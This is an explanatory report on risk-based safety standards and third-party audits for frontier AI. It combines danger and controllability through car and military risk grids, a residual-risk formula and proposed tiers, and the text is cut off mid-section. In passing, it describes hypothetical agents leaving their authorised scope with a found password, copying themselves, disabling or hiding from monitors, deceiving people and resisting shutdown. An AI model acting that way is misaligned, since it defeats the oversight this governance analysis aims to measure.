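# AI safety standards based on dangerous capability and controllability, and their third-party audit

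## What is assessed, against which standard, and by whom

A risk-based AI safety standard sets stricter requirements for AI systems that are more dangerous or harder to control. Dangerous capability is what a system could do that would cause severe harm if nothing stopped it, such as guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. Controllability is how reliably people can keep a system within its authorised scope, observe it, stop it and undo what it did. A system's developer usually knows the most about both but also profits from releasing the system, so governments and researchers want outsiders to check the developer's claims. In a third-party audit, an independent body examines whether those claims are true and whether the developer's practices meet the standard.

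The systems assessed are the most capable general-purpose ones, called frontier AI. Each is built around a model, a very large mathematical function containing numbers, called weights, that a developer adjusts by training the model on data. A system is the model plus the components around it, such as filters, monitoring software and tools like a web browser. The same model can be fairly harmless in one system and hazardous in another.

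### One developer from start to finish

Suppose that a company, Larkfield, has trained a model that writes and runs software. It wants to sell the model as an agent, a system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. (The company and all its figures are invented.)

Larkfield's safety staff begin with a risk assessment. They list hazards, which are anything that could cause harm. Here, the hazard is the model's skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in other people's software. Risk also depends on how likely the harm is and how bad it would be, so the same hazard carries a very different risk when the model runs on an isolated laboratory machine than when it runs on a public website.

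The staff estimate that, without safeguards, customers would try 200 times a year to use the agent for a serious break-in, and that one try in twenty would succeed. That makes ten break-ins a year. Larkfield then adds two safeguards, that is, measures that make harm less likely or less severe: a filter that refuses such requests, and a team that watches for suspicious accounts and shuts them down. Tests suggest that the filter and the team together stop nine in ten of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. What remains is the residual risk:

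200 attempts × 0.05 chance of success × 0.1 that slips past the safeguards = 1 break-in a year.

No real developer has numbers this precise for severe harms, but the arithmetic shows that the claim depends on how well the safeguards work. If they stop only half of the attempts, the residual risk is five break-ins a year, even though the model is the same.

The agent could also cause harm without a malicious customer. During an ordinary job, it might come across a password and use it to get into a machine it has no permission to enter. To estimate that risk, the staff have to assess the agent's controllability: how often it leaves its authorised scope, how soon someone would notice, and whether anyone could reverse the damage.

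The standard can set an acceptance criterion, which is the highest level of residual risk at which a developer may proceed. Suppose the limit is one serious break-in every two years, or 0.5 a year. Larkfield's estimate is above that, so it can strengthen the safeguards, narrow the release or hold the product back. It decides to sell only to customers whose identity it has checked. Its staff expect this to reduce the attempts from 200 to 80, which lowers the estimate to 0.4 break-ins a year.

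For the audit, an outside firm reruns the filter tests on the version that customers will get, reads the records of past alerts and interviews the monitoring team. It finds that the team does not work at weekends, so the figure of nine in ten holds only on weekdays. Larkfield has to staff the weekends or correct its claim. Some months later, the company gives the agent new tools. The old estimate no longer describes the product, so a review starts again from the list of hazards.

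### Where the approach comes from

Most of this chain is already in the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a catalogue of practices that officials published five days before the November AI Safety Summit. It lists setting risk thresholds in advance, tying specific safeguards to each threshold, assessing the residual risk once those safeguards are in place, preparing to pause if they are missing, and getting outside verification. The officials stated explicitly that these practices were optional.

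The catalogue lists both dangerous capabilities and "lack of controllability" under testing, along with societal harms and the security of the system. The UK government used "controllability" more narrowly than the definition above, to refer to a model's own tendency to apply its capabilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. It gave "alignment" and "steerability" as synonyms. Its example was a model that can copy itself to other computers and keep running there. This is at least as much a capability as a tendency, so the two quantities were not clearly separated from the start.

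According to a July 2026 legal alert on Mondaq, California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards. Illinois will also require a yearly third-party audit from 2028. In the European Union, companies can follow a voluntary Code of Practice as one way to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that on 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines.

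### What a standard can bind

A standard is a stated requirement against which someone can check a system or a developer. Some standards set requirements for an organisation's processes. Larkfield, for example, might have to name an officer accountable for safety decisions, assess every model before release and review its safety framework once a year. Others set requirements for a system's performance. Monitoring software might have to flag at least 95 of 100 staged attempts by the agent to leave its authorised scope, each within a minute. Measurement standards specify how testers produce such figures, including which version of the model they use, which tools it gets, how many tries it has and who scores the result.

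A company can fully comply with a process standard and still release a dangerous system, since the process only guarantees that someone checked for danger. A performance standard is closer to what people care about, but its numbers mean little without an agreed testing method. A tester who gives the model one hour and no tools will find it less dangerous than a tester who gives it a week and a full set of tools.

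Process standards are the most developed standards for frontier AI. Companies in many industries already use ISO 27001, an international standard for how organisations manage information security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes certification against it as mature, but assessment of AI-specific risks, such as the theft of model weights, as far less developed. The state laws are also mostly about process. They require a large developer to describe how it sets capability thresholds, but let the developer choose them.

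Measurement is the main weakness of these standards. In a 2023 document, the UK government wanted developers to express thresholds as specific, testable observations, so that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed one. It also acknowledged that many relevant properties had no accepted test, and that nobody could yet tell how well the existing tests predicted behaviour.

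An auditor can assess a developer against any of these standards or against the developer's own policies. But confirming a company's own claims may tell the public almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before deployment. They therefore want auditors to hold companies to outside standards too, including informal best practice.

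### Kinds of check, and who carries them out

An evaluation is a test of a system's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards. When specialists spend a week trying to get Larkfield's model to break into a practice network, they are evaluating it. An audit is broader. Brundage and colleagues define it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The auditor may run evaluations or rely on other people's, and compares the results with logs, minutes and interviews. A company can pass every evaluation and still fail the audit, for instance because it tested one version of the model and released another.

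Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a named product or organisation meets a named standard, usually for a limited time. It normally follows an audit, but many audits produce only a report of findings. A certificate is easier for buyers to use than a report because they don't have to read the findings, but it also leaves out more information.

A developer can decline an evaluator's request for access or negotiate the terms, but it cannot lawfully turn away a government inspector who has statutory powers. The European Commission's new powers are of this kind. The pre-release testing done by the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is evaluation rather than inspection, because developers took part voluntarily and kept considerable influence over its terms. Brundage and colleagues credit the two bodies with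 finding safety problems that developers then addressed.

People who work with standards also sort checks by the relation between the checker and the checked:

- In a first-party check Larkfield examines itself. An internal audit department still counts as first-party, however strict it is.
- In a second-party check somebody with a stake in the transaction does the examining, such as a hospital group that wants to buy the agent.
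- In a third-party check the examiner is independent of both the seller and the buyer.

The labels describe only independence. Larkfield's own engineers can see everything but have reasons to be lenient, while an outside researcher with an ordinary customer account has no such reasons but can see very little. A frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, is meant to combine the outsider's independence with the insider's access. They grade audits by assurance level, or how much confidence the conclusion deserves.

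### Why laws count computing power

A law must first define which developers it covers. The usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would take ten thousand chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 116 days. The definitions are nearly identical in AGORA's archive copy of the Californian act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. All three count the original training run and any later training by the developer. The heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

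The European Union's threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk, whereas the three American laws make the number part of the definition. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what its model can do (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold (Article 51, ai-act-law.eu).

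Legislators know that compute is only a proxy for capability. Larger training runs have generally produced more capable models, and a developer can work out the size of a run before it starts. Capabilities become known later, sometimes only after release. The drafters of the AI Act acknowledge this difficulty in *Recital 111*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend each year from 2027 whether to change the definitions that set the law's threshold. It must consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A direct measure of danger would currently do badly on all three criteria.

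Training compute errs in both directions as a proxy for capability. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, recall a common complaint about an earlier Californian bill with the same threshold: as computing became cheaper, the threshold would cover many models behind the frontier. The alert on Mondaq cites projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of these will presumably be well behind the leading models of their time.

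A dangerous model can also fall below the threshold for training compute. Brundage and colleagues describe a specialised model that does poorly on general tests but has a dangerous capability in one field because of the data its developer chose. California's legislators conceded in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk. The threshold also leaves out improvements made after training, which developers can now achieve by using more computing power each time a model runs or by connecting it to other software. For such reasons, Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the developer, for example on its yearly spending on AI research. The revenue test in the state laws is a small step in that direction.

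Training compute does not indicate how controllable a model is, even if it is a rough sign of how dangerous the model is. Larkfield could run its model in a sealed environment where staff log every action and can halt it at once, or it could give the same model passwords to live servers and keep no logs. The training compute would be the same in both cases. It would also be the same if the company published the weights for anyone to download, although the company could then never recall the model or stop users from removing its safeguards.

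These laws address control at a later stage, in the duties they place on the developers they cover. All three states define catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage, and they list a model evading the control of its developer or user as one way such an incident could happen. The European duties for models with systemic risk also cover loss of control, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

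## Combining danger and controllability in one risk grade

Engineers were grading machines by danger and controllability long before frontier AI. Carmakers follow ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles. Assessors using it combine the severity of a possible crash with the driver's chance of preventing it. Contractors for the US military follow MIL-STD-882E, which combines the severity of an accident with how much freedom the software has to cause one. In both methods, the grade determines how much safety work the maker has to do.

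### How ISO 26262 grades a hazard in a car

The grade is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, followed the procedure for the US road safety regulator. They studied a system that steers a car to keep it in its lane, and considered 48 driving situations. For each hazard in each situation, assessors judge three things:

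- Severity is the harm to people if the crash happens. The classes are S0 (no injuries), S1 (light or moderate injuries), S2 (severe injuries that people will probably survive) and S3 (injuries that are fatal or may be).
- Exposure is how likely the car is to be in a situation where the failure would be dangerous. The classes run from E0 ("incredible") to E4 (high probability).
- Controllability is the ability of the people involved to avoid the harm by reacting in time. The classes are C0 (controllable in general), C1 (simply controllable), C2 (normally controllable) and C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

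The assessors then look up the level:

| Severity | Controllability | E1 | E2 | E3 | E4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | C1 | QM | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | C2 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | C3 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | C1 | QM | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | C2 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S2 | C3 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | C1 | QM | QM | A | B |
| S3 | C2 | QM | A | B | C |
| S3 | C3 | A | B | C | D |

QM (quality management) means that the carmaker's ordinary quality procedures are enough. Levels A to D bring increasingly strict safety requirements. According to Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?*, an event in class S0, E0 or C0 is excluded from the process. Once the assessors have graded every situation, they give the hazard the worst grade any situation received.

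A hazard that could kill (S3) may still get a low grade. For example, it rates only QM if the situation is rare (E1) and drivers can normally control it (C2).

One hazard that Brewer and colleagues graded is lane centering switching off without warning. They rated it B for a driver who is watching the road and D for one who has stopped paying attention. The table gives a D only when a possibly fatal crash (S3) can happen in a common situation (E4) that is hard to control (C3), so all three must apply to the inattentive driver. If attention affects only controllability, the attentive driver's controllability rating must be C1 or better, since C2 would have given a grade of C.

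Brewer and colleagues included the inattentive driver because people predictably misuse automated driving systems. In simulator experiments, drivers who had spent less than an hour in automated driving braked 0.8 to 1.5 seconds later than usual. Other studies suggested that drivers needed about ten seconds to turn their attention back to the road. At the time, ISO 26262 gave no clear guidance on the controllability of highly automated cars, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals, and Brewer and colleagues assumed the worst class, C3.

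A driver's attention doesn't help against every failure. When the lane-centering system actively steers the car out of its lane, the hazard has a risk grade of D even if the driver is attentive.

The difference between B and D also affects the design. The car can respond to a fault by switching the system off in a controlled way and handing the steering back to an attentive driver. If the driver is inattentive, the car may need another way to stay in its lane until the driver is ready.

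### How the US military grades software

MIL-STD-882E, the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), contains two grids. The one for hazards in general combines four severity categories with probability levels, from Frequent to Improbable, to give a risk of High, Serious, Medium or Low. The most severe category, Catastrophic, covers death, permanent total disability, irreversible and significant environmental damage, or a loss of at least $10 million.

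For software, the Department of Defense considers this grid insufficient. Engineers can estimate how often a pump fails from the records of similar pumps, but most software is written for one application and has no such history. The second grid therefore replaces probability with the degree of control that the software exercises over hardware:

1. Autonomous software controls hazardous equipment, and nobody can reliably detect a fault and step in before an accident.
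2. Semi-autonomous software also controls such equipment but leaves time for independent safety mechanisms to intervene. This category includes displays on which an operator has to act immediately.
3. Redundant, fault-tolerant software issues commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent backups for each hazard.
4. Influential software gives operators safety-related information, but they don't have to act on it to avoid an accident.
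5. The last category is software with no effect on safety.

Crossing control with severity gives a software criticality index from 1 to 5:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant, fault-tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

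For index 1, the contractor must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and test its safety in depth. Index 2 drops the analysis of the code, and index 3 drops the analysis of the design as well. Index 4 requires only safety testing, and index 5 requires nothing.

A mistake by a hypothetical fuel-valve program could kill someone. The program gets index 1 if it opens the valve by itself and leaves no time to intervene. It gets index 2 if an operator has to complete every command and there are independent backups, and index 3 if it only supplies information that the operator may use. The possible accident is equally severe in all three cases, but the program needs less checking as people keep more control.

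The index from this second grid sets the minimum checking that assessors need before they can judge the software's contribution to risk. The Department of Defense states that the grid is not itself an assessment of risk. A contractor cannot obtain a low grade by leaving the software unexamined, because if the checks have not been done, the programme manager must either pay for them or prepare a formal acceptance of the risk, which counts as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 and Low for index 4.

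The method is hard to apply to frontier AI. Engineers can read a conventional program's code to see what it will do, but an AI model's behaviour depends on billions of weights that nobody can read that way. According to slides from a 2023 event of the NDIA, a US defence industry association, the standard had no guidance on AI or machine learning and was under revision. By 2024, a working group had found 62 gaps in it, according to NDIA slides from that year. *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications* (Mutuel, 2024) presents an adapted approach from a US Army safety office.

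### A formula for residual risk

Neither the ASIL table nor the software grid includes an estimate of how often something will go wrong. ISO 26262's exposure classes, for example, describe how often a car is somewhere a failure would matter, and not how often its electronics fail. Both methods tell engineers how hard to work on preventing failures. To estimate the harm that remains afterwards, assessors need to multiply four quantities:

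R = N × p × (1 − c) × h

- R is the residual risk, as an average amount of harm a year.
- N is the number of hazardous episodes a year, such as attempts at misuse or occasions when an agent starts to leave its authorised scope.
- p is the chance that the system could complete the harm if nothing hindered it, which testers estimate from evaluations of its capabilities.
- c is the chance that control stops an episode that the system could otherwise complete, which testers estimate by trying out the safeguards.
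- h is the harm from each event that control fails to stop.

The estimate for Larkfield in the previous section had this form, with N = 200, p = 0.05 and c = 0.9. It left out h because it counted break-ins instead of measuring their damage. The following values, also invented, show how danger and control trade off:

| Illustrative case | N | p | c | Events a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 2 |
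| p doubles, control stays the same | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.99 | 4 |
| p doubles, control improves to match | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.995 | 2 |
| p doubles, control gets worse | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.97 | 12 |

If each event costs $5 million, the residual risk starts at $10 million a year and reaches $60 million in the last case.

If p or N doubles, the developer has to halve the uncontrolled share, 1 − c, to keep R constant. If the system in the first row gains ten times as many users and hazardous episodes grow in proportion, the developer has to improve the safeguards enough to raise c from 0.99 to 0.999 to keep the rate at two events a year, even if the model hasn't changed.

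When control is already good, small errors in c matter a great deal. A drop from 0.99 to 0.98 doubles the number of events, while a drop from 0.50 to 0.49 adds only 2 per cent. If a developer reports c as "about 99 per cent", R is uncertain by a factor of two or more.

R is also only an average. Ten events a year that cost $1 million each have the same R as a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a $10 billion disaster. A government may reasonably worry more about the disaster, so assessors should also report severity separately.

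### Why adding scores can give the wrong order

A simpler way to grade systems would be to score danger and lack of control from 0 to 1 and take the average. Compare a powerful, well-guarded system with a weaker, loosely guarded one:

| Illustrative system | Danger | Uncontrolled share | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, well guarded | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Weaker, loosely guarded | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 | 0.24 |

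If danger stands for the chance of completing a harm, the weaker system causes harm in 24 of every 100 hazardous episodes and the powerful one in 20, yet the average rates the powerful system as worse. This happens because the average counts danger even where control prevents the harm. A system with a danger of 1.0 and perfect control would still score 0.50, although it would cause no harm. Changing the weights doesn't solve this, since any positive weight on danger gives such a system a positive score.

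Adding the class numbers reproduces the ASIL table. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything lower gives QM. This addition amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities if each class represents roughly a constant multiple of the class below. Suppose that E4 means ten times as much exposure as E3, and that C3 means ten times as many uncontrolled failures as C2. Moving up one class on either scale then multiplies the risk by ten, so the class numbers act as logarithms. The treatment of class 0 also fits multiplication, because a product with a zero in it is zero.

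### Tiers that demand more proof of control

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, proposed legally binding tiers for AI in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). A system's tier depends on how many of three properties it has to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Autonomy means performing long tasks or complex actions with little human oversight. Generality means a wide scope, including tasks the developer did not specifically train the system for. Intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best or, for a general system, across a broad range of tasks.

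A system with none of the three is in Tier 0 and faces no requirements. A system with one is in Tier 1, where national authorities audit its safety before deployment, partly by attacking it to find weaknesses. A system with two is in Tier 2, where the developer must register before training and later submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level. A system with all three is in Tier 3, where the developer needs approval of its safety plan before training. Before deployment, the developer must also formally prove that the system meets its specifications, including controllability and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove. The institute would also prohibit systems that use more than 10²⁷ operations in training, or more than 10²⁰ operations a second when running, until countries agreed to lift the cap.

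More dangerous systems thus need stronger evidence of control, starting with an audit, then quantitative evidence, and then a proof. This resembles the trade-off between p and c, except that the institute requires greater certainty about c as well as a higher value. A developer could move a system to a lower tier only by making it less autonomous, less general or less capable, not by praising its safeguards.

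The proposal's weakness is that it assigns tiers by counting properties, which is a form of adding scores. The institute gives MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered board and video games, as an example of both strong generality and strong intelligence. That puts MuZero in Tier 2, where its developer would have to quantify the risk of major harm. A narrow system that designs dangerous pathogens better than any expert would have only one of the properties, so it would be in Tier 1 and need only an audit.

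Tier 3 depends on a technique that does not yet exist for large neural networks. The institute suggests that AI may soon write software along with proofs about it, and that this software could replace networks whose workings nobody can verify. Until then, Tier 3 would in practice ban the deployment of any neural network with all three properties. The institute might welcome this, since it argues that most of AI's benefits do not require such systems.

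Its precedent for numerical limits also needs correcting. It puts the permitted risk of a meltdown at a US nuclear plant at less than one in a million a year. According to Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, the US limit is one in 10,000 a year for damage to a reactor's core and one in a million for a large release of radioactivity.

### Tiers based on expected harm

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a University of Oxford research group, brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to discuss a common approach. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results and proposes basing tiers on the likelihood and severity of harm instead of on general properties of the system. In one of its examples, a 1 per cent chance of serious harm might be acceptable and a 5 per cent chance unacceptable. For a relatively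 insignificant harm, an 85 per cent chance might be acceptable and a 95 per cent chance unacceptable. The paper leaves the actual limits to governments and public debate.

To estimate likelihood, assessors would consider the people who might misuse the model and the defences they would have to overcome, as well as the model itself. The same model might give little help to a skilled criminal group but make a serious attack possible for a less skilled one. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply some of this information, since AI companies are poorly placed to study terrorists and criminals.

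In this approach, safeguards can move a system into a lower tier. Under a risk budget, a company could choose any combination of safeguards that brings the risk down far enough. In an example from Caputo and colleagues, which uses arbitrary numbers, a company finds that better training to refuse harmful requests reduces successful misuse by 10 per cent and costs $500,000, then compares that with other safeguards. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe safeguards for each tier, whatever they cost. This is less flexible, but it may be safer while nobody can measure the effect of safeguards well, or if regulators don't trust companies to balance cost against risk.

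Under the risk budget, better monitoring would lower the tier of Larkfield's agent. Under the Future of Life Institute's scheme, the tier would stay the same, and Larkfield would have to prove that the monitoring met the standard for that tier. The risk budget therefore rewards effective safeguards more directly, but it also gives the company more to gain from exaggerating c.

Caputo and colleagues say that attackers can currently remove or get around safeguards, so an extremely capable system may belong in the unacceptable tier whatever safeguards the developer adds. In the formula, c is then close to 0 for the attackers who matter most, and R is close to N × p × h.

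### What a grid leaves out

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) argued that a typical grid of likelihood against severity can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps fewer than one in ten. It can also give the larger risk the lower grade. He found that grids can do worse than random guessing when the more severe hazards are less frequent. One would expect harms from AI to follow this pattern.

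The general grid in MIL-STD-882E can rank a hazard above another that has a much larger expected loss. Suppose a programme defines Remote as a probability between one in a million and one in a thousand. A hazard with a 2-in-a-million chance of a $10 million loss is Catastrophic and Remote, so it is rated Serious. A hazard with a 500-in-a-million chance of a $9 million loss is Critical and Remote, so it is rated only Medium. But the expected loss is $20 for the Serious hazard and $4,500 for the Medium one. This happens because the two losses fall in different severity categories, while the two probabilities fall in the same band.

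The grid can separate the worst hazards from the trivial ones, even though it is unreliable in between. Cox proposed, as a minimum test, that every risk in the top grade should be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Suppose that Occasional covers probabilities from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, and Probable covers those from one in a hundred to one in ten. The smallest financial risk graded High is then an expected loss of $10,000, and the largest graded Low is just under $1,000, so the grid passes.

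For frontier AI, the top severity category causes more trouble because it has no upper limit. An accident that kills one person and an accident that kills a million are both rated Catastrophic. All the catastrophic risks that the American state laws address would be in that one column. A grid designed for AI would need several more categories above Catastrophic.

Supporters of grids can reply that a grade is meant to trigger an action that people need to agree on in advance. This is a good reason to have tiers, but not to discard the estimates behind them. Caputo and colleagues want each category in their grid to correspond to quantitative measures. An assessor can then use the numbers to compare two systems in the same tier and to look more closely at a system near the boundary between tiers.

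### When nobody knows the probabilities

The formula needs values for N, p, c and h, but for the worst harms there is little or no history from which to estimate them. Caputo and colleagues accept that for some risks the margins of error are too large for a number to be useful. They give the severity of a loss of control as an example of something hard to estimate.

Engineers often assume the worst when a probability is unknown. Fault trees are diagrams of how component failures combine into an accident, and according to NDIA slides, analysts typically set the probability of a software failure in them to 1. In the starting example, setting p to 1 instead of 0.2 raises the estimate from 2 events a year to 10. If 10 is still acceptable, nobody needs to know p. But the method works only if the other values are known. If c is also unknown and the analyst sets it to 0, the estimate becomes 1,000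 events a year, which would rule out almost any product.

Analysts can also use ranges. If p is between 0.1 and 0.4 and c is between 0.97 and 0.995, with N still at 1,000, the result is between 0.5 and 12 events a year. If the limit is 20, the developer can proceed without better estimates, and if it is 0.1, the developer has to stop. If the limit is 3, the developer needs more evidence. Narrowing the range for c would help more than narrowing the range for p, because the uncertainty about c changes the result by a factor of six and the uncertainty about p changes it by a factor of four.

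Caputo and colleagues propose a safety buffer for such cases. If the limit is 4 events a year and the estimate could be too low by a factor of two, a system with an estimate above 2 goes into the higher tier. The buffer would be larger where measurement is worse and where the tier is more dangerous, so a developer could reduce it by measuring better. Where the risk can't be quantified at all, they would define tiers by scenarios, with the full scenario as the highest tier and partial versions of it as lower ones. If that proves impossible too, they would base the tiers on capabilities alone.

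Ranges and buffers rely on the true value being near the estimate. That is plausible for common cyberattacks, which organisations already record and report, and which Caputo and colleagues consider well suited to numerical tiers. It is much less plausible for an event that has never happened, and a single figure for R would then make the risk seem more precisely known than it is. The formula can still help people see which assumptions they disagree about.

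### When capability weakens control

A more capable system may be both more dangerous and harder to control, so c may fall as p rises, even though multiplying p by 1 − c seems to treat them as separate. For example, a model that is better at breaking into other people's computers may also be better at disabling the software that monitors it. The Future of Life Institute expects systems in its Tier 3 to be able to deceive people and to resist being turned off by default. In the numerical example, if p doubles and c falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the number of events is multiplied by six.

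Brewer and colleagues describe a similar effect in cars. They cite the Yerkes–Dodson law, a 1908 psychological principle that people perform a task best at a moderate level of arousal. Automation can relieve a driver who has too much to do, but it can also leave the driver with so little to do that their attention drifts. As the car takes over more of the driving, the person who is supposed to correct its mistakes becomes less able to do so.

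The formula holds even when danger and control are not independent, as long as c is measured only on the episodes in which the system could complete the harm. Suppose that testers run 1,000 staged episodes, and that the system could complete the harm in 200 of them. Control stops 180 of those 200, along with all 800 of the others, which were never a threat. The testers could truthfully report that control stopped 98 per cent of episodes, but putting c = 0.98 into the formula gives 4 harmful events when there were 20. The correct value of c is 180 out of 200, or 0.90.

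Assessors also need to calculate h, the average harm, over only the episodes that escape control. If those episodes tend to be the most harmful, because the system or the attacker was unusually skilled, the average over all episodes is too low.

A developer also cannot reuse the value of c from an older model. If a monitoring team caught 99 per cent of an earlier agent's attempts to leave its authorised scope, that result applies only to that agent. If the new agent is better at hiding its actions, Larkfield needs to test the team again, using the new agent and tasks that it can complete.

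## Measuring what a system could do

In the formula for residual risk, p is the chance that a system could cause a harm if nothing hindered it. Developers and outside testers estimate p with dangerous-capability evaluations, in which they give a model every advantage a determined attacker might have. An evaluation starts from a description of the harm and ends with a decision on whether the model needs stricter safeguards.

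### From a threat scenario to a threshold

Evaluators first write a threat scenario that describes who wants to cause the harm, what skills and money they have, and what they would have to do. For Larkfield's agent, the scenario might be a small criminal gang that wants to lock a hospital's computers and demand a ransom. The gang would have to get into the network, take over an administrator's account, spread to the important machines and collect the money without getting caught.

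The evaluators then look for the step where AI would make a difference. The gang can probably buy a stolen password to get in, and a model won't help much with collecting the money. But taking over an unfamiliar network requires skills that the gang lacks, so Larkfield should test that step.

A test task reproduces the step in a setting where nobody can get hurt, such as a practice network. In biology, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) has tasks for three separate steps: writing code for a laboratory robot, designing pieces of DNA that fit together, and getting DNA orders past screening meant to catch dangerous sequences. Every AI agent in the study did better than the median human expert on all three.

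Testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, in a step called elicitation. They switch off the safeguards, improve the instructions, add tools and pay for longer runs. They also choose a harness, the software that gives the model its task and passes its commands to a computer. The harness alone can change the result a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent on a set of puzzle environments with the benchmark's neutral harness and 99.9 per cent with a specialised one, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

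A test score is a lower bound on capability. A model that completes a task without cheating can do that task, but a model that fails may still succeed with a better harness, a larger budget or a more skilled user. Caputo and colleagues also warn that a model's abilities can be uneven, so a test of one skill may miss a dangerous strength in another.

Finally, the evaluators compare the score with a threshold that the developer or a regulator set in advance. OpenAI puts a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, the model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. Terms like "many" and "well-protected" leave room for judgement, so a developer needs a safety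 margin. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Checking whether a level can be ruled out is more cautious than checking whether the model has definitely reached it.

### A laboratory trial with novices

A human uplift trial measures how much a model helps people by comparing those who have it with those who don't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest such trial of novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

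The participants worked without guidance for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks. Their tasks together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the group without AI to succeed. Because so few did, they calculate that the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

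The AI group was ahead in partial progress at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In that group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a very large effect unlikely for these models and users.

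The result is weaker evidence about later models, partly because of where the participants got stuck. In the DNA task, the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, errors that better software can fix. When Liu and colleagues had a robot follow scripts written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high, the robot assembled DNA with the expected sequences. Hong's participants had access to o4-mini too. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that some of the difficulty came from how novices used the models. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues caution against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

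Newer evidence comes mostly from tests on computers or on paper. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an experiment in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate on computer-based biology tasks than those with only the internet. In November, the developer Reflection described a small trial in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either its Beam model or an existing model, Kimi K3. Graders checked the plans for 14 elements, but nobody tried them in a laboratory. Reflection wrote that, given the small sample and an outlier, it could conclude only that neither model gives novices material help. But a small, noisy sample is a reason to draw no conclusion about whether the models help.

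### A simulated attack on a company

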